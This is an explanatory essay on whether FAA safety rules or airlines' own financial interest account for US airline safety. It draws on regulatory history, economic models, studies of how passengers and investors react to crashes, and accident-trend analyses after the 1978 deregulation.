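# Does Regulation or Airline Self-Interest Keep Flying Safe? FAA Rules, the Accident Record and Self-Driving Cars

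## How US airline safety is regulated and what the dispute is about

US airlines operate under detailed federal safety rules, and their passengers very rarely die in accidents. From 2001 to 2017, US passenger and cargo airlines had one fatal accident for every 16.3 million flight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). People disagree about how much of that record is due to the rules. Some hold that competition would push airlines to save money on things passengers cannot see, such as maintenance and crew rest, if the law let them. Others reply that airlines know, without the government telling them, that a crash would lose them customers and an aircraft and bring years of lawsuits. The same disagreement comes up over railways, cars and, more recently, self-driving cars.

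### The FAA, the NTSB and Congress

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces the safety rules for civil flying. It also runs air traffic control, so it operates part of the system it regulates. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* lists some of its detailed rules, including those on cockpit voice recorders (1964), 90-second evacuations (1967) and fire-resistant seat cushions (1984).

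The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, decides its probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Recipients have still carried out 82% of its more than 13,000 closed recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an investigation may find fault with the department's own agencies, which include the FAA. In 2025, for example, the board found that ineffective FAA oversight contributed to a panel blowing out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight.

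Congress sets the FAA's powers and budget, and it can order the agency to write a particular rule. A 2010 law required the FAA to set new limits on pilots' hours. It also required each airline to keep a plan for managing fatigue, according to *FAA Issues Final Pilot Rest Rules*, a summary by the law firm Littler.

### Where the system came from

Fatal accidents were routine in the early years of airline flying, according to the FAA's *brief history*. Pilots flew at 200 to 500 feet so that they could follow roads and railways, and bonfires lit the fields for night landings. Industry leaders believed that aviation would never reach its commercial potential unless the federal government raised safety standards, and at their urging Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The Act put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, enforcing traffic rules and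 investigating accidents.

Both sides of the present dispute can cite this episode. The companies asked for regulation out of self-interest, because they expected to profit from it. But they evidently doubted that they could win the public's confidence on their own.

Crashes kept up the pressure for more federal oversight. One killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931, and another killed US Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a new authority that included a safety board and also had power over fares and routes. President Franklin Roosevelt split the authority in two in 1940. The Civil Aeronautics Administration took air traffic control, certification and enforcement, while the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote safety rules, investigated accidents and controlled the airlines' business.

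On June 30, 1956, a Trans World Airlines plane and a United plane collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, which make pilots responsible for watching for other traffic, and the airspace was not crowded. US air traffic had more than doubled since World War II, and the government had done little to reduce the risk of collision. In the spring of 1958, there were two more collisions, each between a civil and a military aircraft. That August, President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which put safety rulemaking and air traffic control under one independent agency. In 1967 the agency joined the new Department of Transportation and became the Federal Aviation Administration, while accident investigation moved from the Civil Aeronautics Board to the new National Transportation Safety Board.

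The CAB kept its other job, economic regulation. Airlines needed its approval for their routes, the cities they served and the fares they charged. These controls determined which airlines competed and at what price, while safety regulation covers aircraft, crews, maintenance and operations. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the economic controls but left the safety rules in place, so airlines still need the FAA's permission to fly.

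### One rule, from explosion to deadline

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island shortly after takeoff, killing all 230 people aboard. NTSB investigators traced the explosion to a mixture of fuel vapor and air in the center wing fuel tank. The board recommended changes to prevent such explosions. According to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*, it kept the recommendation from 2002 on its Most Wanted List, which names the improvements it presses for hardest.

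The FAA published a proposed rule in 2005, because an agency must normally let companies and the public comment before a rule becomes binding. The aviation industry objected that the cost was too high. The final rule came out in July 2008, twelve years after the crash. It requires equipment that replaces the oxygen in a fuel tank with inert nitrogen as the tank empties. 6abc's *US unveils new rule on airplane fuel tanks* quotes the airlines' trade association as saying that its members would "of course, comply".

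The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) amended both the design standards for manufacturers and the operating rules for airlines. The rule covered new passenger and cargo aircraft with center tanks, as well as 2,730 Airbus and Boeing passenger jets already in service. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) reported that airlines had nine years to refit the jets in service, so the last deadline fell about 21 years after the explosion.

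Before making a proposed rule final, the FAA applies a cost-benefit test, comparing what the rule would cost with the money value of the deaths, injuries and damage it should prevent. For example, the FAA proposed limits on pilots' hours in September 2010, took comments until November, published the final rule in January 2012 and put it into force two years later. According to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Final Rule on Pilot Fatigue*, the agency estimated that the rule would cost passenger airlines $297 million and bring benefits of $247 million to $470 million, so the benefits could be lower or higher than the cost.

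Cargo airlines had fought the proposal. The Cargo Airline Association (2011) called it "fatally flawed" and argued that it offered virtually no safety benefit. The FAA exempted them, and when critics challenged its calculations, it redid them. According to AVweb's *FAA Affirms Cargo Airlines Exempt From Safety Rule*, the new analysis found a cost of about $452 million and a benefit of about $10 million. A freighter carries only a few people, so preventing a crash adds little to the estimated benefit. The Air Line Pilots Association questioned whether the law let the FAA consider cost at all in setting rest limits, and the FAA answered that it did. Pilots who fly freight at night therefore work under looser limits than pilots who carry passengers.

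### How the rules reach an airline

An airline needs an operating certificate from the FAA before it can carry paying passengers. Inspectors then check its aircraft, records and training. If they find violations, the FAA can fine the airline or ground it by suspending its certificate. The Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986) reports that during a period of tough enforcement, American Airlines paid $1.5 million in fines and Pan Am paid $1.95 million, while Eastern was contesting a $9.5 million fine. It also reports that the FAA grounded three small carriers in a single month of 1984. Those penalized can appeal to the NTSB, which received 284 appeals over aviation certificates in 2025.

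The rules are stricter for some kinds of flying than for others. Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations covers the airlines most people fly. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* (2026) define its scope as airplanes with more than nine passenger seats, or cargo airplanes that can carry more than 7,500 pounds. Part 135, which is less strict, covers commuter and charter operators with smaller aircraft. Most private flying falls under neither part and is called general aviation.

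Before a new aircraft model may carry passengers, the FAA must approve its design, a process known as type certification. Through delegation, the agency lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf, because they know the design best and the FAA has too few engineers to examine every part. This creates a possible conflict of interest, since the manufacturer pays these employees.

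### What an accident rate measures

Arguments about airline safety rely heavily on accident rates. A rate divides accidents or deaths by a measure of exposure, such as departures, flight hours or passenger miles (one passenger carried one mile), and the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Suppose a commuter airline makes 100,000 flights of 300 miles with 50 passengers on each, and one crashes, killing all 50. A long-distance airline makes 100,000 flights of 2,500 miles with 150 passengers on each, and two crash, killing all 300.

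| | Commuter airline | Long-distance airline |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger miles | 1.5 billion | 37.5 billion |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures | 1 | 2 |
| Passenger deaths per billion passenger miles | 33 | 8 |

The long-distance airline is twice as dangerous per departure but about four times as safe per passenger mile, because each of its flights spreads the risk of one takeoff and one landing over far more miles. The rate per departure is the relevant one for someone about to board a flight, while someone choosing between flying and driving the same distance needs the rate per passenger mile. Real rates are much lower than the ones in this example.

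The safety record also looks different when measured by accidents instead of deaths. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics recorded 38 US airline accidents and 380 deaths in 1996, then 50 accidents and one death in 1998. The two measures differ largely because the NTSB counts an accident whenever someone dies or suffers serious injury between boarding and leaving the aircraft, or the aircraft takes substantial damage. A flight attendant breaking a leg in turbulence counts as one accident, and so does the loss of a full 747. The NTSB includes sabotage and terrorism in its counts but excludes them from its rates.

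### The two arguments

The regulation argument holds that airlines would provide too little safety if enforceable rules did not require more. Passengers can compare fares and legroom, but they cannot inspect an engine or check how long the captain has been awake. An airline that skimps on safety can sell cheaper tickets, and its careful rivals then have to match the fares. Because crashes are rare, the airline may skimp for years without having one. John Nance, a former airline pilot, made this argument in his 1986 book *Blind Trust*, warning that $99 tickets might lead to passengers' deaths. *America 250*, a history of air travel by the Washington broadcaster WTOP, presents a milder version, that people bought tickets once they trusted flying and that this trust followed the safety standards.

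Supporters of the self-interest argument say that careless airlines already face severe market penalties. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, estimated that a single fatal crash could cost an airline hundreds of millions of dollars in liability claims and lost business. Air Florida never recovered from the publicity after one of its aircraft fell into the Potomac in 1982. The manufacturer McDonnell Douglas lost about $200 million in stock value after one of its DC-10s crashed at Chicago in 1979. The institute also cited a 1979 study by the economists David Graham and Marianne Bowes, who found no systematic link between an airline's finances and its spending on maintenance. Such a link would be expected if competition drove airlines to cut corners, because the poorest airlines would cut the most.

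That finding is weaker support than it looks. Every airline in the study worked under the FAA's maintenance rules, so a struggling carrier may have kept up its spending because the law required it. The institute itself wanted the FAA to keep enforcing the rules strictly, with tough penalties. It objected to economic regulation, and its paper gives no reason to think that airlines would be as safe without safety rules.

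The regulation argument also has a strong and a weak version, and people switch between them. The strong version is that rules are the main cause of airline safety, which is very hard to show because so much else improved over the same decades. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits effective regulation along with safety culture, training and technology, and puts the fatal accident rate of the newest generation of jets at about a third of the previous generation's. The effects of regulation and technology are also hard to separate, since every new jet had to pass type certification.

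The modest claim is that rules add some safety that firms would not have provided on their own. It can be true even if self-interest accounts for most of the safety, and it can be tested one rule at a time. The fuel tank rule is decent evidence for it, because the industry objected to the cost but prepared to refit thousands of jets once the law required it. The evidence on pilot rest is more mixed. Some cargo airlines had improved their rest facilities without a mandate, but their trade association opposed the binding limits. The modest claim leaves open whether the extra safety was worth the cost, and neither example settles that question.

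### The latest figures

Even the current state of the safety record is disputed. In November 2026 the NTSB publicly attacked a *New York Times Magazine* article which concluded that the foundation of the country's air safety record "may be cracking". The board complained that the article "sensationalizes and politicizes tragedies" (Daleo, 2026, *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*).

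North America's accident rate rose from 1.49 per million flights in 2024 to 1.68 in 2025, according to figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, reported by Business Travel Executive. A single year is weak evidence of a trend, though, because even one accident moves the worldwide figures (IATA, 2026). IATA's five-year global average improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

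The NTSB's yearly tables, last updated in April 2026, run to 2024. For that year, the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports 1,201 accidents and 321 deaths in US civil aviation. None of the deaths involved a scheduled commercial airline, while general aviation had 300 deaths on board and 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The NTSB recorded 67 deaths, including 60 airline passengers, when an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on January 29, 2025. It recorded 14 more when an MD-11 freighter crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4.

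## Would airlines be safe without being forced to be?

An airline with no safety rules would still spend money on safety, because a crash would cost it a great deal. How much it would spend depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for and whether passengers would pay higher fares for safer flights. Economists have modeled this choice and measured changes in airlines' bookings and share prices after crashes.

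### How much safety pays for itself

The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

Here S is the chance that the flight does not crash, and e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, including pilot training and rest, maintenance and safety equipment. D is what a crash would cost the airline, including the lost aircraft and legally required compensation to passengers, cargo owners and people on the ground. D also includes later losses from higher insurance premiums, fewer passengers and greater difficulty attracting investors.

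Each further gain in safety costs more than the one before, so e(S) rises ever more steeply as S approaches 1. The expected crash loss, (1 − S)D, falls in a straight line. Their sum is a U-shaped curve, and at its lowest point the slope is zero:

e′(S) − D = 0, so e′(S) = D

The airline keeps spending more on safety until the next small cut in risk would cost as much as it would save in expected crash losses.

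Savage argues that no rational airline would choose less safety than the level that minimizes its total costs, because spending more would both lower those costs and attract passengers. The self-interest argument is right to that extent. But the airline's costs include only its own losses from a crash, and a crash also harms people whom the airline never fully compensates. If their losses are large, the level of safety that is cheapest for the airline is too low for society.

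### A worked example with invented numbers

Let p = 1 − S be the chance of a crash, and suppose that prevention costs a/p per flight, with a = $0.000005. Halving the risk then doubles the cost of prevention. The airline's total cost per flight is a/p + pD. Setting the derivative, −a/p² + D, to zero gives the cheapest risk:

p = √(a/D)

Suppose also that a crash costs the airline $500 million, while the loss to everyone, including the airline, is $2 billion.

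| | Cheapest for the airline | Cheapest for society |
|---|---|---|
| Crash loss counted | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Risk per flight | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Prevention per flight | $50 | $100 |
| Expected loss to everyone per flight | $200 | $100 |
| Prevention plus expected loss | $250 | $200 |

With 10 million flights a year, the airline's choice leads to an average of one crash a year, and the better choice to one every two years. The airline runs only twice the ideal risk even though it pays for only a quarter of the damage, because under this cost formula the risk depends on the square root of D.

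A rule requiring a risk of 1 in 20 million would save society $50 a flight. A rule requiring 1 in 40 million would cost $200 in prevention and $50 in expected losses, for the same $250 total as with no rule, and anything stricter would be worse than leaving the airline alone. The case for regulation therefore depends both on airlines providing too little safety and on the regulator setting the standard roughly right.

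### The regulation argument, premise by premise

The full regulation argument has five premises:

1. Passengers cannot tell how safe an airline is.
2. The airline does not bear the full cost of a crash, because it can go bankrupt and because some of the harm falls on others.
3. Cutting safety saves money now, while any crash comes later.
4. A careful airline cannot charge for its care.
5. A regulator can do better.

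The least controversial of these is that passengers cannot judge safety. According to Savage, even professionals struggle to estimate a single airline's crash risk, partly because many crashes have bizarre causes that may not be the airline's fault.

One reply is that passengers' fear of flying forces airlines to take safety seriously anyway. Savage cites a 1978 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who asked people to rate 30 common risks. Commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. People felt that a crash was certain to kill them and that they could do nothing to escape. Savage infers that passengers value safety very highly and that the market should supply a lot of it. But a general dread of flying does not help passengers choose between airlines. It may even weaken an airline's incentive to improve safety, because in some economic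 models people who overestimate the danger give the airline too little credit for reducing it.

Savage replies more convincingly that passengers can recognize a "notorious" airline even if they cannot rank the ordinary ones. Very low fares may make them suspicious, or they may hear bad reports from other travelers. If passengers could not tell airlines apart at all, theory predicts that every airline would provide only the level of safety that minimizes its own costs, and Savage thinks airlines do better than that. But nobody has worked out how an airline becomes notorious, or how many crashes it takes. And as with Graham and Bowes's maintenance study, safety rules may explain the airlines' good behavior better than watchful passengers do.

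Bankruptcy weakens the incentive to spend on safety because owners cannot lose more than they have invested. If the owners in the invented example had only $20 million left to lose, their cheapest choice would be to spend $10 a flight and accept a risk of 1 in 2 million, ten times the ideal. Owners would also spend too little if bystanders harmed in a crash could not recover their losses.

Liability law and insurance are the usual answers. Lawsuits make the airline pay for harm to other people, and an insurer can pay when the airline cannot. There is some evidence that lawsuits improve safety. Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, compared lawsuits with FAA fines at major US airlines. At an average airline, ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer later injuries, while fines had a negligible effect. Most fines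 between 1990 and 2006 were under $10,000.

This gives the self-interest argument limited support. Lawsuits often follow a bad accident, and injuries would probably fall back afterwards anyway. Funari also measured the effect of fines, not of the rules themselves. An airline may obey a rule because the FAA could ground it, even if the usual fine is small.

In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage (1990) point out that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's safety record rather than the individual carrier's. A careless airline therefore pays about as much as a careful one, and insurance protects it from the consequences of its carelessness, a problem economists call moral hazard.

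Savage notes that even a very careless airline may go several years without a visible rise in its crash rate. This delay makes it more tempting for some airlines than others to skimp on safety. A profitable airline still has good reason to be careful, because a crash could cost it many years of future earnings. An airline close to bankruptcy has much less to lose, and several studies have linked low profits to more accidents, mainly among smaller airlines.

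The fear of losing the company also does nothing to prevent honest mistakes. In an example Savage takes from Nance's *Blind Trust*, a head of maintenance whose superiors demand savings will find it hard to refuse, because nobody can show how much a particular cut adds to the risk. The airline may become less safe without anyone intending it.

The assumption that a careful airline cannot charge for its care holds largely because passengers cannot see that care. Suppose the $1.5 billion that the airline does not pay in the invented example falls entirely on 100 passengers, or $15 million each. Cutting the risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million is worth 75 cents to each passenger. The airline recovers half of the extra $50 through lower expected crash losses, so the cut costs it 25 cents per passenger. If passengers could see the difference, the airline could raise its fare by 50 cents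 and everyone would gain. If they cannot, they will book with the rival that charges 25 cents less.

An airline could tell passengers how safe it is, but Savage notes that the industry considers it unseemly to advertise a better crash record than a competitor's. Such advertising might also remind people that planes crash. Airlines hint instead, for example by praising the experience of their mechanics. The safety records of most mainstream US airlines are statistically indistinguishable. Standard theory predicts more variety, with some airlines selling extra safety at a high price and others less safety at a low one to avoid a price war. Savage attributes the similarity largely to poor information, though he accepts that minimum standards may also narrow the range.

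### Whether a regulator can do better

The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston think that a tougher FAA would make little difference to safety. They wrote *Airlines are Safer than Ever* (2008) in response to news that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly planes overdue for inspection, which led many people to conclude that the agency should be tougher. They argue that airlines will always know more than the FAA about the condition of their own planes and about which precautions matter, and can change their practices long before the FAA can write a new directive. American Airlines, they wrote, no more needs the FAA to tell it how to operate a $50 million jet safely than the owner of a Rolls-Royce needs a government agency's advice on maintenance.

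The comparison with a Rolls-Royce leaves out the passengers. The owner of the car bears most of the loss if it breaks down, while an airline may bear only part of the loss if a plane crashes. The airline in the invented example knows how to reach a risk of 1 in 20 million but chooses 1 in 10 million because that is cheaper. Its superior knowledge does not remove the conflict of interest, although Crandall and Winston have a point that it makes the right standard harder for the FAA to find.

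They also argue that strict enforcement can cause deaths. When the FAA insisted that American comply with a wiring rule, the airline canceled thousands of flights, and many travelers drove instead, which is much more dangerous. In their own research, they found no discernible improvement in safety from the rules of several other federal agencies, including those that regulate cars, workplaces and mines. These findings are a reason to doubt safety regulation in general, but they aren't evidence about the FAA.

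Their evidence on airlines is mainly three examples: Air Florida again, ValuJet and Southwest. ValuJet lost a plane in the Everglades and had to "emerge as a new carrier", AirTran. Southwest, which had never had a passenger killed, had the highest stock market value of any US airline. ValuJet is an awkward example for them, because passengers will find it harder to avoid a notorious airline if it can carry on under another name.

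### What passengers do after a crash

A few famous failures cannot show how passengers usually react. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after fatal US accidents with the demand airlines could have expected without them. They studied demand because insurance covers most of a crash's direct costs but not the loss of customers. They found that accidents had little or no effect on demand before deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards.

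*Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of this research, reports that accidents between 1960 and 1977 had virtually no effect on demand. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost an average of 10–15% of one month's traffic in total, most of it within two months, but this result was at best marginally statistically significant.

Savage reports a stronger reaction in Taiwan, where Wong and Yeh studied the years 1981 to 1999. After a crash, the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average, or roughly half a month's traffic in total. That loss was several times the US estimate but, like the US loss, it was temporary.

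Traffic figures may understate how much a crash hurts an airline if the airline cuts fares to keep its planes full. In *Post-crash airline pricing*, Zotova (2017) found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' only in the months right after the crash of Flight 261.

Passengers have shown equally little lasting interest in the type of aircraft. Rose describes a study of 18 routes that found no systematic change in travelers' behavior in the six months after a DC-10 crashed at Chicago in 1979. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level.

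### What investors do after a crash

An airline's share price should reflect all the future costs that investors expect from a crash. Rose reports that after 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney compared 34 crashes caused by pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. Pilot-error crashes cost shareholders about $22 million to $31 million. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of that loss, so insurers take some account of an airline's record after a crash. The fall in share value was about half as large when the airline was not at fault, but the data were too imprecise to show that investors treated the two groups differently.

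Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, cites an average one-day fall of 2.8% across 138 disasters involving US carriers from 1962 to 2003. Its own analysis of 610 incidents worldwide found that share prices swung sharply after a disaster but settled within 60 days. *Turbulence Ahead?*, a 2025 student thesis by Businskyte at Lund University, found no statistically significant average reaction to accidents between 2015 and 2025.

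Borenstein and Zimmerman judged this fall in share value "quite small" relative to the total social cost of an accident. If share prices are a fair measure of D, then D is well below the full cost, as the regulation argument claims.

The largest penalty in Rose's review is the fall in McDonnell Douglas's stock value after the 1979 DC-10 crash, which the Heritage Foundation cited as an example of market discipline. About half of the loss came in the first four days, and the rest came when the FAA withdrew the plane's certificate and grounded every DC-10. Investors hardly reacted to the 1989 crash, and Rose suggests that in 1979 they may have feared compulsory repairs more than damage to the company's reputation.

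Investors and passengers can punish an airline much more than average. Malaysia Airlines lost two aircraft in 2014. One disappeared on the way to Beijing, and a missile destroyed the other over Ukraine. *When lightning strikes twice* (Corbet, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2021) reports that the airline's shares fell by more than 20% each time. The airline cut its cheapest fares by about 7% after the first loss and by almost 11% after the second. It still lost more than 16% of its European traffic, and the government nationalized it.

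This shows that a crash can threaten an airline's survival, although Malaysia Airlines was already in financial trouble. It is less clear that this threat makes airlines more careful. On the day of the missile strike, 160 flights crossed the same airspace, and almost every airline assumed it was safe. If customers leave an airline because it was unlucky, that gives other airlines little reason to improve their maintenance.

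Scheraga and Ornstein go further in *Market forces and airline safety*, arguing that the costs investors impose after accidents give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. They attribute the share price movements to people trading for short-term gain.

Rose is rightly more cautious. Passengers already know that flying carries some risk, so they may learn little about an airline from a single crash. If they already trust it to be careful, they have no reason to leave. Passengers could react weakly because they are ignorant or forgetful, or because the threat of ruin works so well that no airline dares to be careless. The crash studies cannot separate these two explanations. They do show that an airline usually suffers a modest, short-lived penalty after an ordinary crash, so the self-interest argument has to rely on the rarer threat of ruin.

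### Letting insurers replace the FAA

Some critics of the FAA accept that airlines need outside supervision but want someone else to provide it. Reason's *Insuring Aviation Safety*, written soon after the 1979 DC-10 crash, proposed closing the agency within about five years. A nonprofit modeled on Underwriters Laboratories, which sets safety standards for electrical equipment, would take over its safety work. Insurers would develop the standards and enforce them through the premiums they charged. An insurer that was too lax would lose its own money when a plane crashed, whereas the FAA would not. The DC-10 crash cost about $40 million for the aircraft and $100 million in liability claims.

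The magazine also blamed the FAA for passengers' lack of interest in safety, arguing that people treat airlines as interchangeable because the government approves all of them. This is a serious objection to the evidence on bookings, since passengers might look more closely at safety if they had no regulator to rely on. But they would still need information they could understand, which an insurer's rating or a government rating might provide.

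Insurers could press an airline close to bankruptcy to operate safely. Its owners may have only $20 million to lose, but an insurer liable for $500 million would demand much more care before covering it. For this to work, the law would have to make airlines buy insurance, or the worst of them might go without. Insurers would also have to start judging each carrier separately before a crash, which Moses and Savage found they usually did not do.

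The harder problem is that insurers care only about the claims they will have to pay. If a crash costs them $500 million and society $2 billion, they will accept the same crash risk, 1 in 10 million, that a solvent airline would choose for itself. Courts could close the gap by awarding much larger damages, but then the improvement would come as much from liability law as from the insurers. Moses and Savage cite economic research that favors using both safety rules before an accident and lawsuits after it.

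*Reason*'s own evidence also counts against relying on financial interest. Hasty inspections after the crash found cracks and other defects in the engine mountings of 59 of 134 DC-10s. The magazine blamed the FAA, whose required maintenance checks should have found them earlier. But the airlines that owned the planes had a strong financial interest in preventing crashes, and they also missed the defects. The magazine admitted that insurers would probably "not be eager" to take on the job.

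### Why an airline may want a rule

An airline can be willing to pay for more safety but refuse to do so before other airlines do. The economist Oliver Ranson (2026) argues in *Why is aviation so safe?* that airlines don't have this problem, using the example of two airlines deciding whether to share safety information with each other and with the public. The table compares Ranson's figures with an invented case in which passengers cannot see which airline is careful. Profits are in millions of dollars.

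| | Airlines share safety information (Ranson) | Passengers cannot see care (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Both do it | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one does it | 3 for that airline, a loss for the other | 0 for that airline, 3 for the other |
| Neither does it | 1 each | 1 each |

In Ranson's case, the public rewards sharing, so each airline does better by sharing whatever its rival does, and both share without needing a rule. In the invented case, each airline does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and earn $1 million each. Both would prefer a rule that forced them to be careful, because each would then earn $2 million. An airline in this position might lobby for a standard that it would never adopt alone, and it would want that standard strictly enforced against its competitor.

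This reasoning is strongest if one airline's crash frightens passengers away from the others. The evidence is mixed. In the Taiwanese study, demand for other airlines temporarily fell by 5%. In the US data that Rose reviewed, the eight largest accidents may have raised demand for other airlines by about 1% for a month. Akyildirim and colleagues cite a study in which rivals' shares fell after major disasters but rose somewhat after crashes that killed few people.

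Airlines reported a wider effect after the January 2025 collision over Washington. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, partly blamed the crash for a loss of business, according to Isidore, in *Fear Of Flying Is Pushing Ticket Sales Down*. ABC News (2025) reported that Delta expected $500 million (4%) less revenue than planned that quarter. Consumers were also worried about the economy, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to the crash.

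The head of the Association of Asia Pacific Airlines said that recent accidents had not affected bookings. TTG Asia's *Air travel remains brisk despite prominent accident headlines* supported this by reporting that worldwide traffic was 10% higher in January 2025 than a year earlier. But the Washington collision happened on January 29, too late in the month to have had much effect on that figure.

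An airline may also support a rule for reasons that have little to do with safety. Savage points out that a minimum standard removes the cheapest and least safe flights from the market, so some passengers can no longer afford to fly. An established airline that already meets the standard pays nothing extra and faces less competition from cheap rivals, so its support is poor evidence that the rule is worth what it costs passengers.

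## The 1978 deregulation: fares freed, safety rules kept

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 exposed US airlines to price competition but left the FAA's safety rules in force. If airlines skimp on safety whenever they are under competitive pressure, accidents should have become more common afterwards, or at least stopped becoming rarer. Many people expected this, and economists have looked for evidence of it ever since.

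### What the Act changed

Under the Civil Aeronautics Board, airlines competed mainly on service because they could not freely compete on price. According to the economist McKenzie (1991) in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, the board had approved no new national airline for decades and regularly helped carriers in financial trouble. It had begun to relax its controls before Congress acted. The 1978 Act then removed the limits on fares and routes in stages, and the board closed in 1985. Many new airlines entered the market, and bankruptcy became a real threat to established ones. The number of large jet carriers rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, according to Savage (1999) in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*.

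McKenzie, who favored deregulation, explains how price competition could reduce safety even if the safety rules stayed the same. The FAA's rules set a minimum, which airlines may exceed. If airlines exceeded it while the board protected their fares, a price war could lead them to cut back to the minimum without breaking any rule.

The 1978 deregulation therefore tested how cost pressure affects safety when a legal minimum stays in place, but not what airlines would do without that minimum, because they never had that choice.

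But enforcement weakened. The FAA had to certify dozens of new airlines with a shrinking staff, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. Savage quotes the agency admitting that routine inspection and surveillance were "mostly left undone". In 1981 the government also fired most of the country's air traffic controllers for striking illegally. The accident figures would combine any harm from these changes with any harm from competition.

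### Why critics expected crashes

Critics of deregulation, including John Nance, feared that airlines would cut maintenance and training, that inexperienced companies would enter the business, and that small commuter planes would replace jets on quiet routes. Nance, who warned about $99 tickets in *Blind Trust*, had flown for Braniff, one of the airlines that went bankrupt after deregulation. Many people also expected more collisions as traffic grew. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) quotes the political scientist Frederick Thayer, who wrote in 1986 that competition makes companies "cheat and cut corners".

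In a 1986 survey by the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, half of the pilots said deregulation had greatly affected safety. 10% said they frequently came under pressure to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40% said they sometimes did. Savage notes that the union had its own reasons to dislike deregulation. But he and Leon Moses found that pilots at airlines that were losing money were more likely to complain about training and maintenance, and a general grievance against deregulation would not explain that pattern.

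Critics also cited near misses between aircraft, which rose from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987, but this was weaker evidence. By 1990 the count had dropped to 456, below the 504 of 1978, despite much more traffic. McKenzie adds that most of these events involved private aircraft, and that pilots report more of them when collisions are getting a lot of news coverage.

### Did accidents stop becoming rarer?

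Major airlines averaged 46.5 domestic accidents a year from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 from 1978 to 1990. That comparison does not settle much, because accidents had been getting rarer for decades and would probably have continued to do so under any fare policy. The useful question is whether the decline slowed down. Rose tested this on the years 1955 to 1986 with the equation

ln(accident rate) = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × dereg

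where dereg is 0 before 1978 and 1 from then on. The coefficient b₁ captures the long decline, and a positive b₂ would mean that accidents after deregulation exceeded what the decline predicted. Accidents per departure fell by 6.4% a year, and b₂ came out negative, so accidents were if anything below the trend. The difference was statistically significant only for the raw number of accidents. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler ran a similar test on deaths per passenger mile and also found no break. Savage repeated both tests with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion.

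He got a less comforting result when he fitted a trend line to 1960 to 1978 alone and extended it to 1996. Accidents per departure leveled off around 1980 and ended far above the line. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling along it, at least until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. Rose had made a similar projection from 1955 to 1977 data and found that accident rates stayed close to the line, though Rose's 1991 review put them slightly above it from 1987 to 1990.

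The starting year probably explains part of the disagreement. Accidents per departure fell by 0.4% a year in the 1950s, 5.6% a year in the 1960s and 8.2% a year in the 1970s. A trend line that starts in 1960 leaves out the slow improvement of the 1950s, so it falls more steeply and is harder for later years to match. Savage's data also run six years longer, and accident rates barely changed in those years.

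Accidents per departure can stand still while deaths per passenger mile fall. If the planes that crash carry about as many people as other planes,

deaths per passenger mile = accidents per departure × share of passengers killed ÷ miles per flight

After 1978 the average journey grew from 825 to 990 miles. That alone would cut deaths per mile by 17%, even if each flight were no safer than before. Passengers did benefit from crashes becoming more survivable over the longer run. By Savage's figures, an average accident killed 80% of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40% by the mid-1990s.

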